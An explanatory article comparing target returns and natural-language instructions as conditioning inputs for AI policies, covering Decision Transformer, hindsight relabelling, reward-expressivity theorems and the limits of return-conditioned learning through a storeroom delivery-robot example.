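# Target returns and natural-language instructions as ways of giving an AI policy its goal

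## How a number or a sentence tells a policy what to do

In machine learning, a policy is the rule that an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, uses to pick each action from what it has observed so far. The policy is now usually a neural network, and one network can hold many behaviours, such as quick and slow ways of doing a job, skilled and clumsy ones, or different jobs altogether. A common way to select among them when the agent runs is to give the network a conditioning input alongside its observations, and to train it so that different values of this input produce different behaviour. The input can be a number, the total reward that the agent should collect, or a sentence that describes a task.

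### A delivery robot

One example is a delivery robot that works in a storeroom laid out as a grid. A red, a blue and a green parcel lie in different cells, one cell is the door, and a wet patch covers the shortest way from the red parcel to the door. At each step the robot moves one cell, picks up a parcel or puts one down. The run, or episode, ends after 30 steps. The designers give the robot 4 points for each parcel that reaches the door and no points for anything else.

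Their scoring rule is the reward function, a fixed rule that assigns a number, the reward, to each step. The record of an episode is a trajectory:

$$\tau = (s_1, a_1, r_1, \dots, s_T, a_T, r_T)$$

Here $s_t$ is what the robot observes at step $t$, $a_t$ the action it takes and $r_t$ the reward it gets. The return is the sum of all the rewards, so in the storeroom it can be 0, 4, 8 or 12. The return-to-go at step $t$ is the part still to come, $\hat{R}_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$. (Textbook definitions, including the one that Yao, Zhou and colleagues give in *Bridging Language and Action* (2024), a survey of robots that take instructions, usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor. The methods below mostly do without it.)

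A user could now give the robot either a target return of 8 or the instruction "bring the red parcel to the door without crossing the wet floor".

### The form that both methods share

A target return, such as the number 8, and a natural-language instruction can both serve as the conditioning input $z$ in a policy $\pi(a \mid s, z)$, which gives the probability of action $a$ given the observation $s$ and $z$. A text encoder first turns the instruction into a list of numbers. Training requires recorded trajectories, each paired with a value of $z$ that correctly describes it. The network learns by imitation to assign high probability to the recorded action, given $s$ and $z$.

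The usual way to get $z$ is to describe what happened in an episode after it ends, which is called hindsight labeling. The trajectory then counts as a correct demonstration of how to bring about what the label describes, even if it went badly as an attempt at something else. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, trace the idea to work by Kaelbling in 1993 and a revival by Andrychowicz and colleagues in 2017. *Generalized Decision Transformer for Offline Hindsight Information Matching* (2021) brings return-conditioned methods, goal-reaching methods and learning from unscripted play under one objective. The policy should make $D(I^\Phi(\tau), z)$ small on average, where $I^\Phi(\tau)$ is some statistic of the trajectory and $D$ measures its distance from the requested value. The statistic can be any function of the trajectory,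 such as the return. This objective also appears in *A Survey on Transformers in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). A trajectory can also have several labels at once. *RvS* (2021) includes this in its notation, then compares conditioning on goals with conditioning on rewards.

Counting shows most easily what such a network approximates. For a desired return $d^r$ within $d^h$ steps, Srivastava and colleagues define

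$$B(a, s, d^r, d^h) = \frac{N^a(s, d^r, d^h)}{N(s, d^r, d^h)}$$

The denominator counts the recorded stretches that start in $s$, last $d^h$ steps and earn $d^r$, and the numerator counts those among them that begin with action $a$. The formula therefore reproduces how often each action was taken and does not select the best one. If the robot stood in a certain cell 100 times with the parcels in the same places, the same number of steps left and 8 points still to come by the end of the episode, and it turned left 70 of those times, the policy turns left with probability 0.7.

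One toy environment has only three possible trajectories. From the start, the first action earns 2 points but leads to a step that loses 1, while the second earns 1 point and ends the episode. A table can record which action fits each command. The first action fits "2 points in one step" and "1 point in two steps", and the second fits "1 point in one step". With camera images or continuous positions, an exact match may never recur, so a neural network replaces the table and fills in between recorded cases.

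### The Decision Transformer, step by step

Ordinary reinforcement learning predicts rewards and uses the predictions to choose actions. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed making the desired reward an input instead, in commands such as "get so much reward within so much time". Any two moments in a recorded run define one such command, so a run of 1,000 steps yields about half a million training examples. Srivastava and colleagues turned the proposal into a working algorithm the same year. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) kept the desired reward as an input, dropped the separate time limit and used a transformer, the type of network behind GPT language models.

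Their method starts from a fixed set of trajectories, which may come from any mixture of good and bad policies. The first job is labelling. Software adds up the rewards from each step to the end of the episode and writes the sum next to that step. One recorded episode in the storeroom might look like this (the last column comes into play further on):

| Steps | What the robot does | Reward | Return-to-go | A sentence that fits |
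|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | carries the blue parcel to the door | 4, on step 9 | 8 | "bring the blue parcel to the door" |
| 10–21 | carries the red parcel to the door, over the wet floor | 4, on step 21 | 4 | "bring the red parcel to the door" |
| 22–30 | stands still | 0 | 0 | "wait at the door" |

The trajectory then becomes one long sequence in which each step contributes the return-to-go $\hat{R}_t$, the observation $s_t$ and the action $a_t$, in that order. Step 10 in the table, for example, becomes the number 4, the robot's observation at that step and its first move towards the red parcel.

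Chen and colleagues use returns-to-go instead of raw rewards because the action should depend on the reward the user still wants, which past rewards don't indicate. The transformer receives the last $K$ steps as $3K$ items. (In their Atari experiments, $K$ was 30, or 50 for Pong.) Each type of item has its own learned layer that converts it into a vector, and a mask prevents the network from using later items. The network is trained to predict the recorded action $a_t$ at the position of each state $s_t$, where it also has access to $\hat{R}_t$. The loss is cross-entropy for discrete actions and squared error for continuous ones. The researchers also tried training the network to predict states and returns, but found no improvement.

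This loss treats an aimless episode that earned 0 the same as one that earned 12, and the model learns from the aimless one how to earn 0. A preference for high reward enters only at run time, through the return that the user requests. In an example on a small graph, Chen and colleagues train the model only on random walks, with a reward of −1 for each step spent away from the goal node. When they then condition on the highest possible return, the model pieces together shortest paths.

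At run time, the user sets a target return, say 8, and the network receives it with the first observation. The network outputs an action, the robot carries it out, and the environment gives back a reward and a new observation. The software subtracts the reward from the target, appends the new values to the sequence and runs the network again to get the next action. The target falls from 8 to 4 when the first parcel reaches the door, and to 0 when the second does. From then on, the network imitates parts of the record in which no more points were earned.

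If the reward from the first delivery were not subtracted and the target stayed at 8, the network would imitate episodes in which the robot went on to deliver both remaining parcels, for 12 points in all. The subtraction requires that reward still be measured after training. It can also produce targets outside the range of the training data. For example, a robot that delivers a third parcel on a target of 8 ends up with a target of −4, which no recorded trajectory contains. Srivastava and colleagues ran into a related problem with negative rewards. Subtracting a penalty raises the target, sometimes past anything achievable, so during evaluation they cap it at an estimate of the maximum return.

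On Chen and colleagues' benchmarks, this loop was broadly competitive with standard methods for learning from fixed data. They contrast it with text generators that take a constant class label, such as a topic. An instruction is usually constant too. "Bring the red parcel to the door" reads the same before and after the delivery, so the policy has to recognise from its observations that the job is done.

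### Where the sentences come from

A language-conditioned policy, $\pi(a \mid s, l)$ with $l$ for the text, can learn from the same imitation loss. The labels take more work.

Sometimes the instruction exists before anyone acts. Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018) built *BabyAI*, a grid world much like the storeroom, with coloured balls, boxes, keys and doors. Software samples an instruction, such as "put the blue key next to the green ball", and a starting layout. A hand-written bot carries out the instruction, and a network learns to copy the bot. The instructions come from a small artificial grammar that allows $2.48 \times 10^{19}$ of them. Because the grammar fixes what each one means, a program can check whether a sequence of actions fulfils it. Even these instructions can leave out something the agent needs, such as the key to a door it is told to open.

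Collecting demonstrations on a physical robot one instruction at a time takes a lot of work. In *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, Lynch and Sermanet (2020) collected the behavior first and the instructions afterward. People controlled a simulated robot remotely and played with whatever was on the table. The researchers then showed untrained annotators clips of one to two seconds and asked which instruction would take the robot from the first frame to the last. These hindsight instructions covered less than 1% of the data. The remaining clips were labeled with their own last image. Two encoders mapped images and sentences into one shared space of values $z$, so a single policy could learn from both. At test time the user gave only text. *Provable Interactive Learning with Hindsight Instruction Feedback* (2024) explains that people without expertise can easily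 describe a trajectory, while producing a correct robot trajectory is difficult.

Computing a return-to-go takes one addition per step, and an image label is already in the record, but Lynch and Sermanet point out that there is no such shortcut from an observed state to a sentence. A person or a model has to judge what the robot did. *Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a language model to make that judgement, and recent robotics work uses models that also process images. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, apply one to failed attempts. If a robot told to "put the green container in the bowl" puts the tape in the bowl instead, the attempt becomes a successful example of "put the tape in the bowl". With this method, a physical robot arm that never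 succeeded at first reached a 56% success rate within 160 attempts, compared with 22% for the same reinforcement-learning method without the relabelling.

Unlike summing rewards, this method needs safeguards because the labelling model can be wrong. Xu and colleagues warn that the model will usually produce some instruction even when the robot only moved by accident, so they let it answer that nothing happened and use a second query to grade each attempt against the new instruction as 0, 0.5 or 1.

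Several sentences can correctly describe the same steps. For steps 10 to 21 in the table, "carry the red parcel across the wet floor" would be just as true as "bring the red parcel to the door", and the network learns to connect that route with whichever words the annotator chooses. *CoachSI* (2026) uses this freedom to change the instructions after data collection. While the robot collects data, a vision-language model gives it one small step at a time. For the successful runs, *CoachSI* then keeps the observations and actions but replaces the step instructions with the sentence for the whole task, so the policy learns to do the whole task from that one sentence.

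### How the text enters the network

The simplest design joins a vector representing the instruction to one representing the observation. In *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation* (2021), a ready-made language model produces the instruction vector, an image encoder produces a vector from the camera picture, and a few ordinary layers map the two together to an action. The imitation agent with this design had trouble learning different behaviour for different instructions, which suggests that a network given the text may not use it.

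Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues use a recurrent network to process the instruction. The network's output rescales and shifts the features that other layers extract from the robot's view of the grid, so the words "red ball" can strengthen features that respond to red things and to balls.

Most current robot policies start from a large pretrained network that handles text and images. Yao and colleagues define a vision-language-action model as one that processes language, images and robot actions within a shared or tightly coupled architecture. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example with about 5 billion parameters, most of them in the pretrained part. The model predicts a short run of future actions from recent observations and a prompt. The prompt contains the instruction and can also include a quality score from 1 to 5 and the episode's length in time steps. Human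 annotators assigned the quality scores to the training episodes. At run time the user can specify the task in words and request top quality and high speed with numbers, so a designer can use both types of input.

### What the user gets to choose

With a target return, the designers choose the reward function before training and compute every label by adding up rewards. The user then chooses only the target. If the policy works as intended, "Return 8" gets two parcels to the door. The user can't use that number to specify which two parcels to deliver or to tell the policy to avoid the wet patch, because delivering any two by any route earns 8. To discourage crossing the wet patch, someone would have to add a penalty to the reward function, recompute all the labels and retrain the policy.

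An instruction also lets the user choose what the robot should achieve. The sentence about the red parcel specifies the object and rules out a route. A different user could ask the same trained policy for the blue parcel without anyone changing the reward function, and imitation on labelled demonstrations needs no reward function at all. The instruction still leaves much unspecified, such as whether the robot should fetch the other parcels afterwards.

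Numbers, like sentences, can specify detailed goals. In a 2019 report, Schmidhuber included commands for "more than this reward", for reaching a given state, and for visiting a state at least three but not more than five times. He also suggested describing a robot's behaviour in speech or text and training it on the descriptions, so the report covers both inputs of the delivery robot. The formula allows both because $z$ can be anything. In practice, though, each additional numeric command needs its own input and its own computable definition before training starts, while a new sentence can reuse words that appeared in other combinations during training.

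That freedom is limited because the network can connect words with behaviour only through its training pairs and what its pretrained parts have already learned. If every annotator in the storeroom wrote "bring the red parcel to the door" and nobody mentioned the floor, a user can still type "without crossing the wet floor", but nothing in the robot's own data links those words to a route.

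## Theory: which objectives a number or a sentence can express

The reward function, the target return and the instruction are separate layers, each with its own limits. Most of the theorems concern the reward function and apply only partly to target returns.

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) borrow the distinction between syntax (form) and semantics (meaning) from linguistics. A reward of 7, for example, is syntax, and it has meaning only through how the whole reward function ranks behaviours.

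### Tasks that no reward function captures

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and conveys it to a learning agent, Bob, through a reward function. Bob then maximises the expected return, with later rewards discounted. The reward function must be Markov, which means that the reward for a step depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, and not on anything that happened earlier. Alice can state her task in any of these forms:

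| Form of the task | Definition | Example in the storeroom |
|---|---|---|
| Set of acceptable policies | a non-empty set of deterministic policies, with all others unacceptable | every policy that keeps off the wet patch |
| Partial ordering of policies | a ranking of some policies against others, with the rest unranked | the dry route above the wet route, and the wet route above standing still |
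| Partial ordering of trajectories | the same kind of ranking for sequences of states and actions of a fixed length | red parcel at the door within 20 steps above red parcel at the door within 30 |

A reward function expresses a ranking of policies if their expected returns from the starting state are in the same order, and a ranking of trajectories if the trajectories' returns are. It expresses a set of acceptable policies if every policy in the set is optimal and every other policy has a lower expected return. A looser version lets the acceptable policies have different expected returns, as long as each has a higher one than every unacceptable policy.

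For each of the three forms, Abel and colleagues prove that there is an environment and a task in it that no Markov reward function expresses. Their example for acceptable policies has two states and two actions, and it fits the storeroom with a small change. Suppose the robot passes two junctions and turns left or right at each. At the second junction, its observation doesn't show which way it turned at the first. Alice wants one left turn and one right turn, in either order, perhaps to spread the wear on the wheels. Let $x_L$ and $x_R$ be the rewards for the two turns at the first junction, and $y_L$ and $y_R$ those at the second. Then

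$$(x_L + y_R) + (x_R + y_L) = (x_L + y_L) + (x_R + y_R)$$

The left side adds up the returns of the two acceptable routes, and the right side those of the two unacceptable ones. Both sides contain the same four numbers, so they are equal, and the acceptable routes can't both earn more than both unacceptable ones. Discounting only rescales the $y$ terms, so it doesn't help. A similar problem arises when the task is to keep moving in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is, because any reward function that makes all four straight-line policies optimal also makes mixtures of them optimal.

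The theorem shows only that such tasks exist. To see how common they are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. Under nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no reward function that expressed them, and the share of such sets grew as the policies in a set became less alike. They caution that these trends may depend on the environments they chose. Abel and Ho later restate the theorem as if every finite environment contained an inexpressible task. That is too strong, because in an environment with a single state, a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the others expresses any set of acceptable policies.

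An efficient algorithm can find a suitable reward function for a task in a known finite environment or determine that none exists. But a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments without having a single one that works in all of them.

One remedy is to give the reward function memory. A reward machine does this with a small automaton that tracks the agent's progress and changes the rewards accordingly. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026), an office robot gets 1, 2 and 10 points for completing sub-tasks in the right order. A reward machine could also record the robot's first turn and reward the opposite turn at the second junction.

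More expressive methods also have gaps. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective. Reward machines and linear temporal logic (a logic with operators such as "always" and "eventually") can each express tasks that the other cannot. The researchers found no method that was both dominant in expressive power and straightforward to optimise with current techniques.

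### Priorities, risk and possibilities

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines three classes of tasks that people might plausibly want. Skalse and Abate require the reward function to rank all policies correctly, including mediocre ones, because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment.

The first class involves several objectives at once. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward function can replace a rule for combining objectives only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum of them. Absolute priorities can't be written as a weighted sum. Suppose that keeping off the wet floor always comes first and deliveries only break ties. Policy A delivers the red parcel for 4 points but crosses the wet patch with a small probability $\varepsilon$. Policy B stands still. The priority rule ranks B above A for any $\varepsilon >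 0$. With a penalty of $M$ points per crossing, A has an expected return of $4 - M\varepsilon$, which beats B's 0 when $\varepsilon < 4/M$. No finite penalty is large enough for every $\varepsilon$, and giving no points for deliveries would remove the tie-breaker. By the same theorem, a single reward function can't express the goal of maximising whichever objective is doing worst, or of maximising one objective once another has reached a threshold.

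Skalse and Abate illustrate risk aversion by comparing a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. The gamble has the higher average, 5.5, but a cautious user may prefer the sure 5. Economists model such caution by applying a curved function to the payoff, so that each extra point counts for less. Skalse and Abate prove that no new reward function can build in this curve if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and the new returns must order every conceivable trajectory as the old ones did. The new returns can then differ from the old ones only by a constant and a change of scale. There are exceptions if the order must hold only for the trajectories possible in one environment, for instance an environment where no state can be reached by two different routes.

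Skalse and Abate's third class, modal tasks, depends on what the agent could do as well as on what it does. Their example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". In a single known environment, a designer can list the states from which the agent cannot return and penalise them. No single reward function does this in every environment, because those states differ between environments.

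Skalse and Abate conclude that a Markov reward function can express "almost no" tasks in these classes, meaning that the exceptions are degenerate cases within each formal class. A strict priority rule, for example, reduces to an ordinary reward function if the lower-ranked objectives are constant, or always agree or directly conflict with the top one. For modal tasks, the claim is about rewards that work across environments. Nobody has counted the tasks that people want, and many of those may be weighted sums. The claim also depends on ranking every policy. If the task is only to make one deterministic policy optimal, a reward function can always do so by giving 0 for the action that the policy would take and −1 for any other.

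### What a target return adds

These theorems are about agents that maximise. A return-conditioned model instead aims for a specified return, so it can do some things that a maximiser can't. If the robot at the two junctions gets 0 points for a left turn and 1 point for a right turn, a maximiser turns right twice and earns 2. If the user asks for a return of 1 and the policy works as intended, the robot takes one of the two routes that Alice wanted. The return-to-go provides the memory that the reward function lacked. It is still 1 after a left turn, so the robot then turns right, and it is 0 after a right turn, so the robot then turns left.

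*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) uses a similar device in planning, adding to the agent's state a "stock" that tracks the reward so far. Abel and Ho cite it for goals such as keeping a return within a given range.

Still, the user has only one number to choose. After training, the available behaviours are

$$\{\pi_g : g \in \mathbb{R}\}$$

where $\pi_g$ is the policy that starts with target $g$. This is a one-parameter family. No value of $g$ can separate two trajectories with the same return, such as the deliveries of different pairs of parcels that all earn 8. Their later returns-to-go may differ if the points arrive at different times, but the software works those out from the rewards, and the user has no say in them.

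A bit is the amount of information needed to settle one yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. If a policy behaves differently at $K$ levels of the target, the user's choice of target carries at most $\log_2 K$ bits. The storeroom has four possible returns, so the limit is 2 bits. Allowing a target of 7.9 as well would raise the limit only if the policy behaved differently at 7.9 than at 8. A full request needs four yes-or-no answers, one for whether each of the three parcels should reach the door and one for whether to keep off the wet patch. There are therefore 16 possible requests, and four target returns can't distinguish them all.

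A target of 0 or 12 identifies exactly which parcels to deliver, but 4 and 8 each fit three different sets. If the user is equally likely to want any of the eight sets, the target conveys on average about 1.8 of the 3 bits needed.

A designer could get around this by giving the parcels different values. With 1 point for red, 2 for blue and 4 for green, every set has its own return, and a target of 5 can only mean red and green. The return has then stopped measuring how well the robot did and has become a code. In this code, 3 means red and blue, and 4 means green alone. The two numbers are neighbours but have no parcel in common, which is awkward for a network that tends to treat similar inputs alike. (All of this assumes that the robot's actions settle the return. Chance outcomes and poor coverage, which the next section takes up, narrow the user's choice further.)

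A target return is well suited to specifying how much a policy should achieve. With a target of 4, the robot should deliver one parcel and stop, even if it could deliver three. A maximiser would need a different reward function to do that. Abel and Ho list satisficing, or settling for something good enough, among the kinds of goals that go beyond Markov reward. The instruction "Deliver exactly one parcel" expresses the same goal, but a desired level of return is hard to put into words when the reward combines, say, speed, energy use and wear. A user can request 70% of the best recorded return without being able to describe what the robot would then do.

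This precision depends on the scale of the rewards. As Abel and Ho explain, classical utility theory treats two utility functions as equivalent if they differ only by a constant and a positive scale factor, because both represent the same preferences. To set a target return, though, the user needs to know the actual scale as well as the ranking. If the designers double the points to 8 per parcel, a maximiser behaves as before, but a target of 8 now means one parcel instead of two. If they add 1 point for each of the 30 steps, every return rises by 30 and a target of 8 is out of range.

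### What an instruction means, formally

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Language Control Diffusion*, a paper on robots that plan from text, assume that the agent doesn't know the true reward function and has to infer it from the instruction. Formally, it needs a map

$$\psi : \mathcal{L} \to \mathcal{F}$$

from the set of instructions $\mathcal{L}$ to a set of reward functions $\mathcal{F}$. The agent should then maximise the expected return under $\psi(L)$ for the instruction $L$ it received. The instruction changes what counts as success but has no effect on how the environment responds to actions.

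The map here is a definition, and the system never computes a reward function from the text. Zhang and colleagues assume access to expert trajectories paired with instructions, which reduces the problem to imitation.

If $\mathcal{F}$ contains only Markov reward functions, this reading of instructions cannot represent tasks that no Markov reward function can express. For example, "Always go in the same direction" is clear in English, but no Markov reward function matches it.

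An instruction can also stand for a set of end states. Colas, Akakzia and colleagues (2020), in *Language-Conditioned Goal Generation*, use a simulated robot arm with three coloured blocks. Nine yes-or-no facts describe an arrangement: whether each of the three pairs is close together, and whether each block is above each of the others. The arm can reach 35 of the 512 combinations. The user gives one of 102 simple sentences, such as "get red above green". A generative network takes the sentence and the current arrangement and produces a target arrangement that satisfies the sentence. A policy that learned, without language, to reach arrangements then moves the blocks to match the target.

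On average, 16.7 of the 35 arrangements satisfy a sentence. That is almost half, so a typical sentence gives only about one bit of information about the final arrangement, even though a choice among 102 sentences could carry between 6 and 7 bits. In the storeroom, a target return of 8 narrows eight sets of parcels down to three, which gives about 1.4 bits.

Sentences have the advantage that they can be combined logically. If each sentence stands for a set of end states, "and" means the arrangements that satisfy both sentences, "or" means those that satisfy either, and "not" means all the other arrangements that the agent discovered in training. When Colas and colleagues tested 500 random logical combinations, the arm succeeded in 74% of cases on the first attempt and 94% within five attempts, compared with 89% and 99% for single sentences.

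Target returns don't combine this way. If one target of 4 is meant for the red parcel and another for the blue one, their sum, 8, fits the blue and green parcels equally well.

An agent has to combine its goals before it plans. In Abel and Ho's example, a rat can aim for a large piece of cheese and a small blue one, or for the large piece and a small pink one. If it plans a path for each goal and averages the two, it might go straight to the large cheese and miss both small ones. To collect all three pieces, it has to combine the goals before planning a path.

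A set of end states can't express everything in the robot's instruction, because "without crossing the wet floor" is about the route. Cachet, Dance and Sigaud (2024), in *Bridging Environments and Language with Rendering Functions and Vision-Language Models*, also translate text into a single target configuration, and they exclude tasks with no natural final configuration, such as juggling and cycling. Constraints on the route call for a set of trajectories instead. In linear temporal logic, the robot's instruction could be

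$$\lozenge\,\text{red parcel at door} \;\wedge\; \square\,\neg\,\text{robot on wet floor}$$

where $\lozenge$ means "eventually", $\square$ "always", $\wedge$ "and" and $\neg$ "not". For any trajectory, the formula is either true or false. The position of the "not" relative to time matters here. "Eventually not on the wet floor" would allow the robot to cross. English often leaves this open. "Don't leave the parcel on the wet floor" could mean never putting it there, or only not having it there at the end.

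### Why a sentence needs an interpreter

The formula has a fixed meaning once someone has defined its terms, but an English sentence fixes an objective only together with an interpreter, which may be a person, a program or a trained network. Cachet and colleagues use a vision-language model as the interpreter. It scores how well a description matches images of a simulated humanoid in many poses, and they choose the pose with the best score. Some poses that looked acceptable from one camera angle were badly wrong from others, so the researchers averaged the scores over several views. The same text can therefore lead to a different goal when the interpreter changes.

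A speaker's words can also serve as evidence about what the speaker wants. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) takes this approach and infers rewards that should guide the agent in new situations as well as in the one that prompted the words. In its simplest form, the inference follows Bayes' rule:

$$p(R \mid l, s) \propto p(l \mid R, s)\, p(R)$$

Here $p(R)$ is how plausible the reward function $R$ was before the speaker said $l$, and $p(l \mid R, s)$ is how likely a speaker who wanted $R$ would be to say $l$ in situation $s$. The result is a probability distribution over objectives, which may still be spread across many of them even when the sentence is clear.

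"Bring the red parcel to the door without crossing the wet floor" leaves at least these points open:

- **Unstated side constraints.** The speaker presumably doesn't want the robot to push the blue parcel into the wet patch on its way, but the sentence doesn't mention it.
- **Vague terms.** One wheel on the edge of the patch may or may not count as crossing, and "to the door" could mean in the doorway or next to it.
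- **Missing trade-offs.** If boxes block the dry route, the sentence doesn't settle whether a delivery is worth getting wet.

For example, suppose the interpreter considers two reward functions. Both give 4 points for the delivery, but the mild one subtracts 1 point for a crossing and the strict one subtracts 100. As long as there is a dry route, the same plan is best under both. Once the boxes block that route, crossing earns 3 under the mild function and −96 under the strict one, while staying put earns 0. A robot that maximises its expected return over both functions should cross only if the probability $p$ of the mild one satisfies $3p - 96(1-p) > 0$, which requires $p$ to be above about 97%. That probability has to come from the interpreter's prior beliefs about speakers and wet floors.

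Interpreters also have to judge how broadly an instruction applies. If a user asks for the red parcel today, red parcels may be important in general, or this one may just have been the handiest. *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022) models this with a horizon, the number of decisions the speaker had in mind. A listener that assumes a horizon of one learns only about the choice at hand and generalises cautiously, while one that assumes a long horizon applies the words widely and can read too much into them. In simulations in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022), a listener that assumed a longer horizon than the speaker intended did worse than one that took the words literally. Inferring the horizon along with the rewards reduces the risk of reading too much into an instruction.

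### What a trained policy can act on

A policy can act only on words that its training has linked to behaviour, so the bit count for target returns also applies to instructions, with $K$ as the number of different behaviours that instructions can produce. The BabyAI grammar allows enough different instructions to carry 64 bits, but if a policy responded to them in only four ways, its user could convey only 2 bits, as with a target return in the storeroom.

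A network can also learn to generate arrangements that satisfy a sentence but were not paired with it in training. In Colas and colleagues' data, the average sentence came with only 3.4 of the 16.7 arrangements that satisfy it. Even so, 93% of the generative network's proposals were valid, and in 100 tries it found 97% of the valid arrangements. For sentences left out of training, 90% of its proposals were valid. These conditions were favourable, because every sentence describes a change in one of the same nine facts and the network had seen closely related sentences.

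Colas and colleagues contrast their method with a policy that takes the sentence directly as its input. They argue that such a policy, trained to put the red block close to the green one, would only push red towards green, although a pyramid or a stack would also satisfy the sentence. Which of the permitted behaviours a policy produces depends largely on its training data. The instruction-following experiments discussed later measure which behaviour models produce when an instruction permits several.

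## Theory: what a model infers when told the outcome

In recorded data, an action can come before a high return without being a good way to get one. A return-conditioned model learns only which actions came before which returns, so its response to a target depends on what produced the recorded returns.

### The data-generating policy, reweighted

Let $\beta$ be the policy that generated the training data. It may be a mixture of several robots and human operators, in which case $\beta(a \mid s)$ is how often they took action $a$ in state $s$ overall. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, a return-conditioned model learns the probability that $\beta$ took $a$ in $s$, given that the return from there on was $g$. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, use Bayes' rule to split this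 probability into two factors:

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(g \mid s, a)}{P_\beta(g \mid s)}$$

The fraction is how often the return $g$ followed action $a$ in a given state, divided by how often $g$ followed across all actions in that state. If the fraction is above 1, the model takes $a$ more often than the data-generating policy did.

Suppose the delivery robot was in a certain cell 100 times, and turned left 60 times and right 40 times. It earned 8 points after 42 of the left turns and 18 of the right turns. A return of 8 therefore followed 70% of left turns and 60% of all turns. With a target of 8, the model turns left with probability $0.6 \times 0.7 / 0.6 = 0.7$.

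An action that $\beta$ never took keeps a probability of zero, whatever the target. The formula uses how often an action led to exactly the return that the user requests, not the action's average return. A bad action can lead to that return more often than a good one.

### Asking for luck

Brandfonbrener and colleagues show this with a single choice between two actions. The safe action always gives a return of $1 - \varepsilon$, while the gamble gives a return of 1 with probability $\varepsilon$ and 0 otherwise. The policy that generated the data took each action half the time.

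With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the safe action pays 0.9 and the gamble pays 0.1 on average. A return of 1 is the highest in the data, so a user might well ask for it. It never followed the safe action, and it followed one gamble in ten, so it occurred in 5% of all episodes. The formula gives

$$\pi(\text{safe} \mid 1) = 0.5 \times \frac{0}{0.05} = 0, \qquad \pi(\text{gamble} \mid 1) = 0.5 \times \frac{0.1}{0.05} = 1$$

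The model gambles every time and earns 0.1 on average. The policy that generated the data chose at random and earned 0.5. More data would not help, because the formula already assumes unlimited data.

Making the environment more predictable doesn't help either. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the gamble almost always returns 0 and the safe action returns 0.99. A model with a target return of 1 still gambles every time, so its average return is now 0.98 lower than the safe action's.

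In this example, the user can fix the problem by asking for 0.9, which only the safe action ever paid. That requires knowing which recorded returns came from skill. In another of the researchers' examples, no target works. Both actions pay either 1 or 0, the good one paying 1 with probability 0.9 and the bad one with probability 0.1. The data-generating policy took the good action only 10% of the time. The possible targets then give:

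| Target | Weight of the good action | Weight of the bad action | Probability of the good action | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | about 1% | 0.11 |

No other return occurs in the data, so the formula is undefined for a target such as 0.9. The best average return the user can get is 0.5, although always taking the good action would average 0.9. Conditioning improves on the data-generating policy, which averaged 0.18, but it falls short of 0.9 because the bad action's higher frequency in the data exactly cancels out the good action's better odds.

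### When the model does deliver the target

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove a positive result. A return-conditioned model comes close to its target on average if three conditions hold:

1. From every starting state, the data-generating policy earns the target return with probability at least $\alpha$. This is a condition on coverage.
2. At every step, the state and action determine the reward and the next state, except with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The starting state can still be random.
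3. The target falls by exactly the reward received at each step, as it does in the Decision Transformer.

If each reward lies between 0 and 1 and an episode lasts $H$ steps, then

$$\mathbb{E}[f(s_1)] - J(\pi_f) \le \varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

where $f(s_1)$ is the initial target and $J(\pi_f)$ the average return that the model earns. If chance plays no part after the start ($\varepsilon = 0$), the right side is zero. A user who then asks for the best achievable return gets an optimal policy, provided that this return occurs in the data.

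The term $1/\alpha$ reflects the fact that luck can account for a larger share of the records of a return when that return is rarer. If a return occurs in half of all episodes and chance interferes in one episode in a thousand, nearly all the records of that return show actions that reliably produce it. If the return occurs in only one episode in a thousand, every record of it may be a fluke, as in the gamble, where all the episodes that earned 1 were lucky.

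The guarantee weakens quickly as episodes get longer. Suppose that the delivery robot gets 1 point per parcel, which brings its rewards into the required range, and that it earned the target return in 10% of recorded episodes. If it slips in one step out of 10,000, the bound for 30 steps is $0.0001 \times 12 \times 30^2 = 1.08$, so on average the robot falls short of the target by at most about one parcel. If it slips in one step out of 1,000, the bound is 10.8 parcels. The storeroom has only three, so the theorem guarantees nothing, although the robot may still do well in practice.

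Brandfonbrener and colleagues use examples like the gamble to show that the dependence on $\varepsilon/\alpha$ can't be improved by more than a constant factor. Each example lasts only one step, so they don't show whether the factor $H^2$ can be improved.

### How much data a high target needs

So far, the model has had unlimited data. With a limited set, it also makes errors in estimating the formula, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues bound the additional loss by

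$$\frac{C}{\alpha}\,H^2\sqrt{2L}$$

Here $L$ is the network's expected prediction error, and $C$ limits how much more often the new policy visits any state than the data-generating policy did. The coverage condition is also stricter, because the current target must now have probability at least $\alpha$ in every state along the way, as well as at the start.
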